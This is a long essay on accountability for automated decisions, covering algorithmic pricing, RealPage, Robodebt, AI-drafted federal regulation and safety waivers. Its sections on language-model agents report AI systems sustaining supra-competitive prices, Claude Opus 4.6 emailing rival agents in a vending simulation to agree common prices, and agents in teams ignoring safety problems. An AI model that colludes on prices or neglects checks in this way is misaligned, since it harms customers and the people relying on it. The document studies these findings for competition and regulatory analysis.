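When both programs had been charging $1.78 and one cut its price, the other dropped to about $1.54 in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program that had cut its price lost 3 to 4 per cent of its long-run profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, a pattern that is consistent with punishment and hard to explain as prices drifting back to normal.

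When the programs gave little weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), the profit gain fell to 0.16, as theory predicts if the threat of later punishment is what keeps prices up.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes more sceptical work by Abada and Lambin, which suggests that such programs explore too little and that forcing them to explore more pushes prices towards the competitive level. The two explanations can both be partly right. In about half of the main experiment's sessions, each program had found the best possible response to the other, and the average loss from imperfect responses was only 0.2 per cent. Simple incompetence is therefore unlikely to explain much once learning has finished, but the learning process itself could still have been biased.

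### Eight years of practice

The more damaging objection is that the programs take a long time to settle. With mid-range settings, they took 850,000 periods on average, which would be about eight years for a shop that changed its price every five minutes.

In *Artificial Collusion* (2026), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel add that both sellers have to start the same algorithm at the same moment, with the same settings and price lists, although the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried earned more. To arrange all this, companies would practically need a cartel agreement already.

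Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, noting that profits began to rise long before learning ended and that companies could train their programs in a simulation first. But when the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though that was still thousands of periods. The objection largely holds for Q-learning in ordinary shops, but it leaves open what happens with the software companies actually buy.

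### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Germany requires stations to report their prices, so economists had detailed price data but no list of which stations had bought the software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in the stations' behaviour.

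A station counted as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed sharply within four weeks: how often it changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to the weather. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopted the software might have had other reasons to raise prices, such as a struggling competitor. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a proxy for headquarters' decision to adopt it, which should depend less on local conditions. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports that, on this basis, the software raised margins by roughly 15 per cent.

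Adopting the software did not raise margins at stations without a local competitor. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. If the software had merely forecast demand better, a lone adopter or a local monopolist should have gained too. Stations in fully automated markets also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, but no quicker to match a rise.

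Drivers paid for the higher margins. The study is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it can't show how, because nobody outside the industry knew whether neighbouring stations had bought the same program.

### Language models need only 300 rounds

A company can use a language model to set prices without first training it for years. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 into Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each copy received the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor being a computer.

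Prices ended above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected them greatly. Repeatedly telling the model not to undermine profitability produced profits close to a monopolist's. Telling it that undercutting usually sells more products led to lower prices, but they still averaged $1.69. Telling it to prefer earlier profits to later ones should make punishment less of a threat, but this did not change the average price.

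Because the models kept notes, the researchers could run an experiment that nobody could run on human managers. They reset the simulation to an early period, replaced one model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the simulation continue. The model's prices rose substantially. Changing the written plans therefore affected pricing in this experiment, although a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to why it acts.

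Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was $1.79 and the profit gain about 0.43, lower than with GPT-4 under the same instructions but still far above competitive levels.

In these experiments, both sellers used the same model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put cheap models from four companies into a market with four sellers, where the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. Each combination was tested in 20 runs of 200 periods each.

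| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | $1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | $2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT sellers had a negative profit gain because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Buyers and sellers both lost, so a regulator who looked only at profits would mistake this market for a competitive one.

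Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50, and prices then fell until they settled. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to keep prices high, but competitors that charged a few cents less took its customers.

After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five. Calvano's programs punished undercutting much more strongly. The high prices here may therefore depend less on threats than on the models' tendency to leave a stable price alone, which a more alert competitor could exploit. Lee also switched off most of the models' reasoning, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the companies' best models would compare.

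Competition between agents can also push prices down. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, had language models bid for freelance work over 100 rounds. When the platform published the previous round's winning bids, the agents undercut each other and prices kept falling. Clients paid less, but the agents also spent less time on training that would have improved their work. Visible prices make it easier both to punish competitors and to undercut them, so transparency alone doesn't determine which will happen.

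### Agents that bargain and work together

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested trade in real goods between AI agents. In December 2025, 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, told Claude in an interview what they wanted to sell or buy. Their agents then haggled on Slack without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

The company ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

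People with the weaker agent did not notice, and they rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 11 preferred their results with Haiku, the weaker model. The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading things they could spare, so the dollar amounts may not carry over to other markets. The failure to notice is more worrying than the amounts, because people who don't know they got a bad deal have no reason to ask for an explanation.

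Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated this kind of trade with agents for 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of having a better product. This helped fast sellers and hurt both customers and slower businesses with better offers.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Andon Labs' simulation in which several agents run competing vending machines, Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its competitors to propose common prices. They agreed on $2.50 for most items and $3 for water, and gained at the expense of the simulated customers. Unlike Calvano's programs, the agents made an explicit agreement that anyone could read.

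Teams of agents can also act less safely than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), by Srinivasan and colleagues, traced much of this difference on software and consulting tasks to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Letting them criticise each other did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did. This is an example of Bovens's problem of many hands, which a well-run office would also address by making one person responsible.

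Paliskara and colleagues, in *Worse Together* (2026), studied four simulated settings with shared resources. Users as a group did worse when each had a separate agent than when one agent served them all. An agent that serves only its own user has a reason to take more than a fair share, which leaves less for the others. But a single shared agent would have the power of a small central planner, and someone would have to decide whose interests it puts first.

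### A cartel without an agreement

American and European competition law both prohibit agreements to fix prices, but neither generally prohibits a company from watching a competitor's prices and responding. If human vending machine owners had sent the emails in Andon Labs' simulation, prosecutors could have used them as evidence of an agreement, but the sellers in Calvano's and Lee's markets would have left no such evidence. Clark and Ershov note that a company that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most countries, even if prices rise.

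The law takes this approach because a court can't easily tell a collusive price from one that reflects high costs, and it can't order a manager to ignore a competitor's prices. The second reason applies less to software. Calvano and colleagues point out that a court could demand the program and test it in a simulated market, and Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could do so before anyone uses it.

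Such a test would also need to include the program's likely competitors. In Lee's experiment, markets had a profit gain of 0.72 with four copies of Gemini, 0.92 with Gemini and Claude, and 0.35 with Gemini and GPT. The regulator would also need the program's exact instructions, because a single sentence in the instructions changed GPT-4's prices considerably. Telling models not to collude seems to be a poor substitute for testing. Lee reports that when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried this in simulated markets where sellers choose quantities, it did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Their paper, *Institutional AI* (2026), builds on earlier experiments in which language models divided up a market without communicating.

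### RealPage and the price of a flat

The main American case concerns software that gave prosecutors more grounds for a case. Landlords sent RealPage, a Texas company, private data such as the rents in newly signed leases. Its software combined data from competing landlords and recommended a rent for each flat. Economists call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement because the landlords all deal with the same hub, RealPage, and need not talk to each other.

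The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords had agreed to share sensitive data and align their rents through its software. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but according to the complaint, RealPage made accepting easier than rejecting and offered a setting that accepted recommendations automatically.

RealPage settled with the department in November 2025. Under the terms:

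- The software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old.
- It must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices.
- It must stop collecting private information through market surveys.
- A court-appointed monitor checks that it complies.

The age limit matters because last week's leases show what a competitor is charging now, while last year's mostly show how tenants respond to prices. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Landlords separately agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle tenants' claims, so most of the money came from the software's users.

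RealPage argues in its defence that its software responds to demand and helps to fill empty flats. Suppose a landlord with 100 flats charges $2,000 a month, and a local employer closes, leaving only 85 flats let and a monthly income of $170,000. If a rent of $1,900 would fill 93, income rises to $176,700 and eight more households have a home. A cautious manager might take months to make that cut. But maximising income can also leave more flats empty. In a good year, letting 93 flats at $2,100 earns $195,300 a month, while letting 96 at $2,000 earns $192,000.

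In a study of American rental buildings, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that rents in buildings with such software rose more in booms and fell more in slumps than rents in neighbouring buildings. Yet rents were also higher where more landlords used the software, and the researchers estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in affected flats. The first finding supports the defence that the software helps landlords respond to demand, but it does not justify pooling private data, because a landlord can spot falling demand from its own empty flats and from advertised rents. The settlement still allows software that does this.

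Two state laws go further than the settlement. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that gathers data from several owners and recommends prices, even if the data are public. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It prohibits both using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and pressuring anyone to adopt the price such an algorithm recommends. It also makes such cases harder to dismiss early.

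Sharing software does not always break federal law. Guests sued Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing program, and a federal appeals court rejected their case in August 2025. The guests had not shown that the program passed confidential data from one hotel to another. Sellers like Lee's each use a different model and see only public prices, so they are even further from what these laws prohibit.

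Prosecutors may nevertheless ask such companies to explain themselves. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in May 2026, in a speech that Fish and colleagues quote, that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance", he said. To meet that standard, a company would have to test its pricing agent against other agents before letting it set prices, and keep the results.

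## Governments that let software decide or draft rules

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a program that became known as Robodebt to look for people who had received too much in benefits because they had under-reported their wages. Officials could have explained the program in one sentence, but they avoided doing so for years. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

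### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. The program divided that sum evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. From January to June she has no wages, reports none and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

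| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not relevant, as she made no claim | A$100 |

The program calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. A 10 per cent penalty brings the claimed debt to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

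The actual benefit rules were more complicated, but they allowed the same mistake. Averaging is accurate only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Many people on benefits do casual work or move in and out of jobs, so averaging assigns some of their wages to weeks when they earned nothing. Peter Whiteford, a social security expert, called the method "completely flawed" in a study described in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. He said experts had long known that recipients' earnings were unstable.

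### The recipient had to prove the program wrong

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, established how the scheme worked. The law blog barnoldlaw reprinted much of the commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Its officers used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipients and, if necessary, asking employers for details. Under Robodebt, a mismatch between the records was enough to create a debt unless the recipient could explain it. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week.

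A case went through these steps:

1. The department sent the recipient the employer's figure and told her to confirm or correct it online.
2. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the figure, the program averaged it.
3. If the averaged earnings were too high for the benefit she had received, the program created a debt, often with the penalty.
4. The department took the money from her benefits, tax refund or bank account, or sent debt collectors.

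Even an honest answer could create a false debt. The woman in the example could correctly confirm that she had earned A$26,000 that year and get no warning that the program would then spread it over 26 fortnights.

Disproving a debt was often difficult. The department asked about wages from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and some letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. According to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, this implied that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. The department went ahead anyway, and by late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against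 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online system.

Under Robodebt, a debt took effect unless someone stopped it, like the bread order at the third step of the bakery's ladder. The bakery's own shop manager could stop the order, but Robodebt left stopping the debt to the person who would have to pay it, who had no power to demand records from an old employer. The department measured its success by reviews completed and money saved, so unanswered letters improved its results.

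One woman lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Beach wrote of many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt claim, and the Royal Commission knew of several suicides.

### What ministers and officials knew

The first legal warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, that the scheme would need new legislation.

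Within weeks, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that said no legislation was necessary. They left out any mention of averaging and wrote that the way the department assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March. Holmes found that Morrison never asked why the legal advice seemed to have reversed, and that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make that obvious inquiry".

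By January 2017 the press was widely reporting false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services gave him a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who thought the department could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or court decision. When the Ombudsman's office asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning but falsely said the scheme had since changed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful. Holmes also found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

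A tribunal rejected averaging in many appeals, but each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method. The government stopped only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process broke the law.

Robodebt illustrates Johnson's point that people, rather than complex technology, can leave nobody answerable for what a machine does. The program did a division that anyone could check, and officials had a written warning before it started, so it did not create a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense.

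The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. Publishing the method would probably have exposed Robodebt's error early, because a welfare lawyer could have found it in minutes. Publication would reveal much less about an AI model whose decisions depend on billions of numbers.

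### Refunds first, findings against people later

The government had already refunded A$707.9 million when it settled the first class action, and it agreed to pay another A$112 million without admitting liability. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement in June 2021. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), he wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. He reasoned that one should usually choose a mistake over a conspiracy as the explanation, and he saw little evidence that they knew averaging was unlawful.

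The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants tried to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Beach approved this second deal on 23 June 2026. It includes A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to run the payment scheme and A$13.5 million in legal costs.

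About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). After A$35 million goes to the company that financed the case, the average share is about A$3,500. Most people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which could bring more. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says they will receive the money before the end of 2026, but Beach expected the fixed payments to take until February 2027 and the individually assessed ones until July 2028. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported in August that the company that financed the case had gone to the appeals court over its own payout.

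Robodebt's two settlements were worth up to A$660.5 million together, which excludes the cost of running the scheme and undoing it. SBS News puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, but that figure appears to be the sum of both settlements and all the cancelled debts. Cancelling the debts was not a real loss, because the government was never entitled to them. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

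Refunds could come first partly because they required less proof. A claimant only had to show that a debt had no legal basis, and the department's records could establish this for hundreds of thousands of people at once. Blaming an official requires evidence of what that person knew. The second class action also claimed misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew, or recklessly ignored the possibility, that an act was unlawful and would probably cause harm.

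The first settlement also delayed that evidence. The government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, so no official had to explain the scheme to that court. Morrison was prime minister until May 2022, and his successor's government set up the Royal Commission. Refunds also come from the state rather than the officials, which gets money to victims sooner but leaves less reason to find out who did what. After the Texas price order, by contrast, officials soon lost their posts, but the bills were not cancelled.

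Findings against individuals began with the Royal Commission. In September 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct, but those who had left largely escaped penalties. Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate, partly because it could not impose sanctions. It reversed that decision after a dispute over its head's conflict of interest.

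The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found two of the six corrupt. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission attributed his failure to spot the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Holmes's criticism can still be right, because a minister can neglect a duty to ask questions without being corrupt.

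The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to it could not be used in a criminal trial. Australian law lets the commission force witnesses to answer but limits the use of those answers against them. This helps the commission learn what happened but makes it harder to punish anyone. In Bovens's terms, the two officials had to explain themselves and received a judgement, but this came more than ten years after the scheme began, and the main consequence was damage to their reputations.

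### An AI list of rules to repeal

Robodebt's software applied a policy that officials had chosen. In 2025, American officials began using AI to help choose which federal regulations to repeal. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that President Trump created, built the tool, and the Washington Post obtained a presentation about it dated 1 July 2025. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, DOGE wrote that about 100,000 of more than 200,000 regulations "can be deleted". Agencies were to finish their own lists of regulations to repeal by 1 September, and DOGE said this would take each agency less than four weeks.

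Geek News Central's *DOGE has built an AI tool* (2025) reports that the housing department had already used DOGE's AI tool to make "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections", and that the consumer finance regulator had used it to write all its "deregulations". These are DOGE's own figures. Such decisions do not repeal rules, which stay in force until the agency completes the legal steps for removing them. DOGE aimed to eliminate half of all federal regulations by 20 January 2026, but most were still in force after that date.

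The Guardian's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations* (2025) described a tool that looked for rules no longer required by law. That is a poor test of whether a rule should be removed. Congress often allows an agency to regulate something without requiring it to, so a rule can be optional, lawful and useful. AI can help find the relevant statute, but choosing to remove an optional rule is a policy decision. Removing a rule also affects everyone it protects, whereas a waiver suspends it only for chosen firms.

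Even an accurate tool would make many mistakes at this scale. If 5 per cent of its 100,000 recommendations were wrong, 5,000 rules would be on the list by mistake. A lawyer who spent an hour checking each recommendation would need more than 50 years of full-time work. Agencies could divide that work, but they probably could not finish it in four weeks on top of their other duties.

### A draft safety rule in 20 minutes

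The Department of Transportation wants AI to write new rules as well. Its regulations cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Citing department records and interviews with six employees, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft rules with a version of Google's Gemini. In December a presenter had told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

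The officials argue mainly that software would save time. A complex rule can take years, and the department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. The presenter reportedly called most of the introductory text in such documents "word salad" that a machine could write.

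There is a good case for drafting rules faster. If a rule would prevent ten deaths a year, finishing it nine months sooner would save seven or eight lives. Faster drafting could also help agencies remove requirements that no longer serve a purpose. But if a rule takes three years and drafting accounts for nine months of that, a program that drafts it instantly still leaves more than two years of work. And if a court rejects the rule because of a careless mistake, the agency may have to start again.

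Zerzan's standard makes such mistakes more likely. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. One employee recalled that the document Gemini produced at the demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Mike Horton, the department's former acting head of AI, compared the plan to giving the work to "a high school intern". The presenter expected employees to catch errors, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. In the experiments with doctors and radiologists, people who checked AI suggestions often accepted wrong ones.

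The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported the plan. Other technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was leading a wider effort, and one called that claim marketing. Opponents generally cannot challenge a plan like this in court before it produces a final rule.

### What an agency must be able to explain

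The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to follow four steps to make or repeal most federal regulations.

| Step | What the agency must do | Where AI can save time | What officials must still understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Publish the proposal and its legal basis | Finding related laws and drafting | What problem the rule should solve |
| Comment | Let the public respond and consider the responses | Sorting and summarising comments | Which objections should change the rule |
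| Reasons | Explain the final rule and answer important objections | Drafting the explanation and checking references | Why this option is better than the alternatives |
| Court review | Defend the rule with the reasons it gave at the time | Organising the evidence | How the evidence supports the choice |

If no official understands a draft rule, public notice keeps some of its value because outsiders can still read the draft and find mistakes, but public comment loses much more. Suppose a draft requires pipeline inspections every five years, and an engineer writes that older pipes corrode too fast for that. An official who knows why the interval is five years can judge whether the objection defeats that reason. If nobody knows, the agency can ask the model for a reply, but the reply may be a new argument for a number that nobody had a reason to choose.

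The Supreme Court has enforced the duty to give reasons against the Department of Transportation before. In 1981 the department's road safety agency repealed a requirement for cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurers including State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Court ruled against the repeal because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags. A tool that checked only whether Congress required the rule would also have missed that alternative.

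Courts could catch an invented study or a contradiction, but they may be less able to detect reasons that no official held. Judges normally review the written record and do not question officials about how they reached a decision, so a fluent and consistent explanation might pass even if a model wrote it after the choice was made. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected as contrived the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, but it had unusually detailed evidence of how officials had reached the decision. Keeping the model's prompts and drafts would give courts similar evidence about AI-written rules.

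Senior officials have always signed rules that other people drafted, so using AI for the writing does not by itself make the stated reasons false. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, told ProPublica that it made sense to try these tools, but with a lot of scepticism. Unlike an AI model, a human drafter can usually tell the person signing why a number is there and what the alternatives were. An agency could preserve this by requiring an official to defend each draft to sceptical colleagues, without the model's help, before publishing it. That would add about an afternoon per rule to a process that takes years.

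Agencies can sometimes skip notice and comment if they have "good cause", such as an emergency. E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI* reported that Trump ordered the quick repeal of "unlawful regulations". His April 2025 memorandum told agencies to use the good cause exception where they could. If an agency relied on an AI tool to declare a rule unlawful and then skipped public comment, the people most likely to notice a mistake would learn of the repeal only after it was final. They could still sue, but like the recipients of Robodebt letters, they would have to prove the error themselves.

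## What happens to accountability when rules are waived

A government can waive a rule for a limited time, rather than repeal it, to see what happens when a slaughter line runs faster or software renews prescriptions. Someone still has to be accountable if the trial goes wrong. Waiving a safety rule can make that harder to arrange, because the rule does more than set a limit.

### What a safety rule supplies

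Suppose a law requires the bakery chain to keep a guard on every dough mixer, and a mixer breaks a baker's arm. To judge the chain by that rule, an investigator only has to check whether the guard was in place. Such rules often also require maintenance records, allow inspections, and specify who must answer for the machine, here the employer. Without the rule, the baker would have to show what a careful employer would have done, perhaps with no records of what this one did.

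Suppose the chain wants to test a mixer that has no guard but stops when a camera detects a hand. The state could allow this in several ways.

| Kind of waiver | Standard | Records | Inspections | Duty-holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different limit, such as stopping within a tenth of a second | Replaced | Kept, often with extra reports | Kept | Kept |
| No fines during the test | Kept | Kept | Kept, with less at stake | Kept |
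| No licence needed to do the work | Partly lost | Kept only if the waiver requires them | Weaker, with no licence to withdraw | Lost unless the waiver names one |
| Complete exemption | Lost | Lost | Lost | Left to general law |

A waiver can improve accountability if it replaces a vague rule with a number and requires reports. Waivers for American meat plants did require reports for a while, but the government later dropped that requirement.

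### Faster lines in meat plants

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, limits the speed of the evisceration line, where machines and workers gut carcasses. Chicken plants in its newer inspection system may run at up to 140 birds a minute. In 2014 FSIS gave 20 plants waivers to keep running at up to 175, as they had in an earlier pilot.

In 2019 the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) abolished the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour for pork plants in a new inspection system, and the United Food and Commercial Workers Union sued. A federal court in Minnesota struck down the change in 2021 because the agency had not considered its effect on workers. FSIS then allowed some pork plants to run faster under temporary waivers, on condition that they collected data on worker safety.

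FSIS also hired researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, to study how line speed affects workers. According to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2025), they collected data in 11 chicken plants that had waivers and in six pork plants, and analysed monthly data from other participants. FSIS's *Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study (PULSE)* shows that they looked for musculoskeletal disorders, such as carpal tunnel syndrome, and for breathing trouble from the chemicals that plants use to kill bacteria.

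In results released in January 2025, the researchers found that 81 per cent of the poultry workers and 46 per cent of the pork workers had an increased risk of musculoskeletal disorders (MEAT+POULTRY, *FSIS publishes new details on line speeds, worker safety risks*, 2025). FSIS said line speed was not the leading factor, but the California Department of Public Health notes that the poultry study found a significant link between risk and piece rate, the number of tasks a worker performs each minute.

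These findings are compatible. Suppose four workers trim birds on a line that runs at 140 a minute, so each handles 35. At 175 birds a minute, each handles almost 44. If the plant adds a fifth worker, each handles 35 again. A researcher who compares plants may then find no link between line speed and strain, because the faster plants hired more people.

Each side emphasised the findings that suited it. The National Chicken Council, the industry's lobby, headlined its summary *Independent Study Finds No Correlation*, though it conceded that a higher piece rate raises the risk unless a plant adds enough workers. In OSHA's *Statement from Acting Labor Secretary on USDA study's worker safety data* (2025), Julie Su replied that injuries were too common and often went unreported, and that plants could reduce the added risk from faster lines. The researchers recommended more staff or slower speeds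 for specific jobs, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *USDA says pig, poultry workers have high injury risk* (2025).

The evisceration limit is a crude way to protect workers, as the industry says, but a waiver that raises it without requiring the fifth worker lets each plant decide whether to hire one, and the plant saves a wage if it doesn't. The plants in the study knew that researchers were watching and that their permission was temporary, so they may have staffed their lines better than other plants would. A risk of 81 per cent suggests that many of these jobs would be hazardous at the old speed too.

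In March 2025 the Department of Agriculture extended the waivers and told plants to stop submitting worker safety data because, it said, research had found no direct link between processing speeds and injuries. This claim went beyond the study, which found a link that depends on staffing. The department's instruction also ended the collection of data that could have shown whether plants kept enough staff.

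In February 2026, the government proposed making the higher speeds permanent. All chicken plants could run at 175 birds a minute. Under FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026), pork plants would choose their own speed as long as they maintained "process control". An inspector could slow the line if the plant lost control or if there was too little time to inspect each carcass, but both tests concern the meat, not the people cutting it. According to Hogan Lovells' *USDA proposes to increase line speeds*, the proposals would also end the worker safety statements that plants must submit.

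The Meat Institute, a trade group, said in *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* that certainty would let companies invest and help to lower prices. Consumer and labour groups objected in the Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) that the standard of process control was vague and that pork plants have no performance standard for Salmonella. The institute's point about certainty is a fair objection to waivers that a new administration can end, but it is not a reason for a permanent rule to require less information than the temporary waivers did.

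Federal safety inspectors can still visit the plants. But Congress repealed their rule on repetitive strain in 2001, so inspectors have to rely on an employer's general duty to prevent serious hazards. As in the cases about Amazon's warehouses, they then have to argue about what pace of work is too fast.

### A program that renews prescriptions

Utah's best-known waiver for AI removed a licence requirement. Normally only a licensed professional may renew a prescription there, but in October 2025 the state agreed to let a program made by Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants and blood thinners. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office cannot grant such a waiver alone and needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing.

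A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The program checks a prescription database, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses, and then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

The three parties signed the contract even though its title is still Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It relaxes several rules:

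- The division will not punish Doctronic for letting an unlicensed system authorise these renewals.
- It will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the program decided, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.
- The program does not have to create the medical records that other telehealth providers must keep and give to patients.

A pharmacist can therefore see a doctor's name on a renewal even though the division has promised not to discipline that doctor for it. This is fair to the doctor, who might otherwise become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. But it leaves the duty with the company alone, which has no medical licence to lose.

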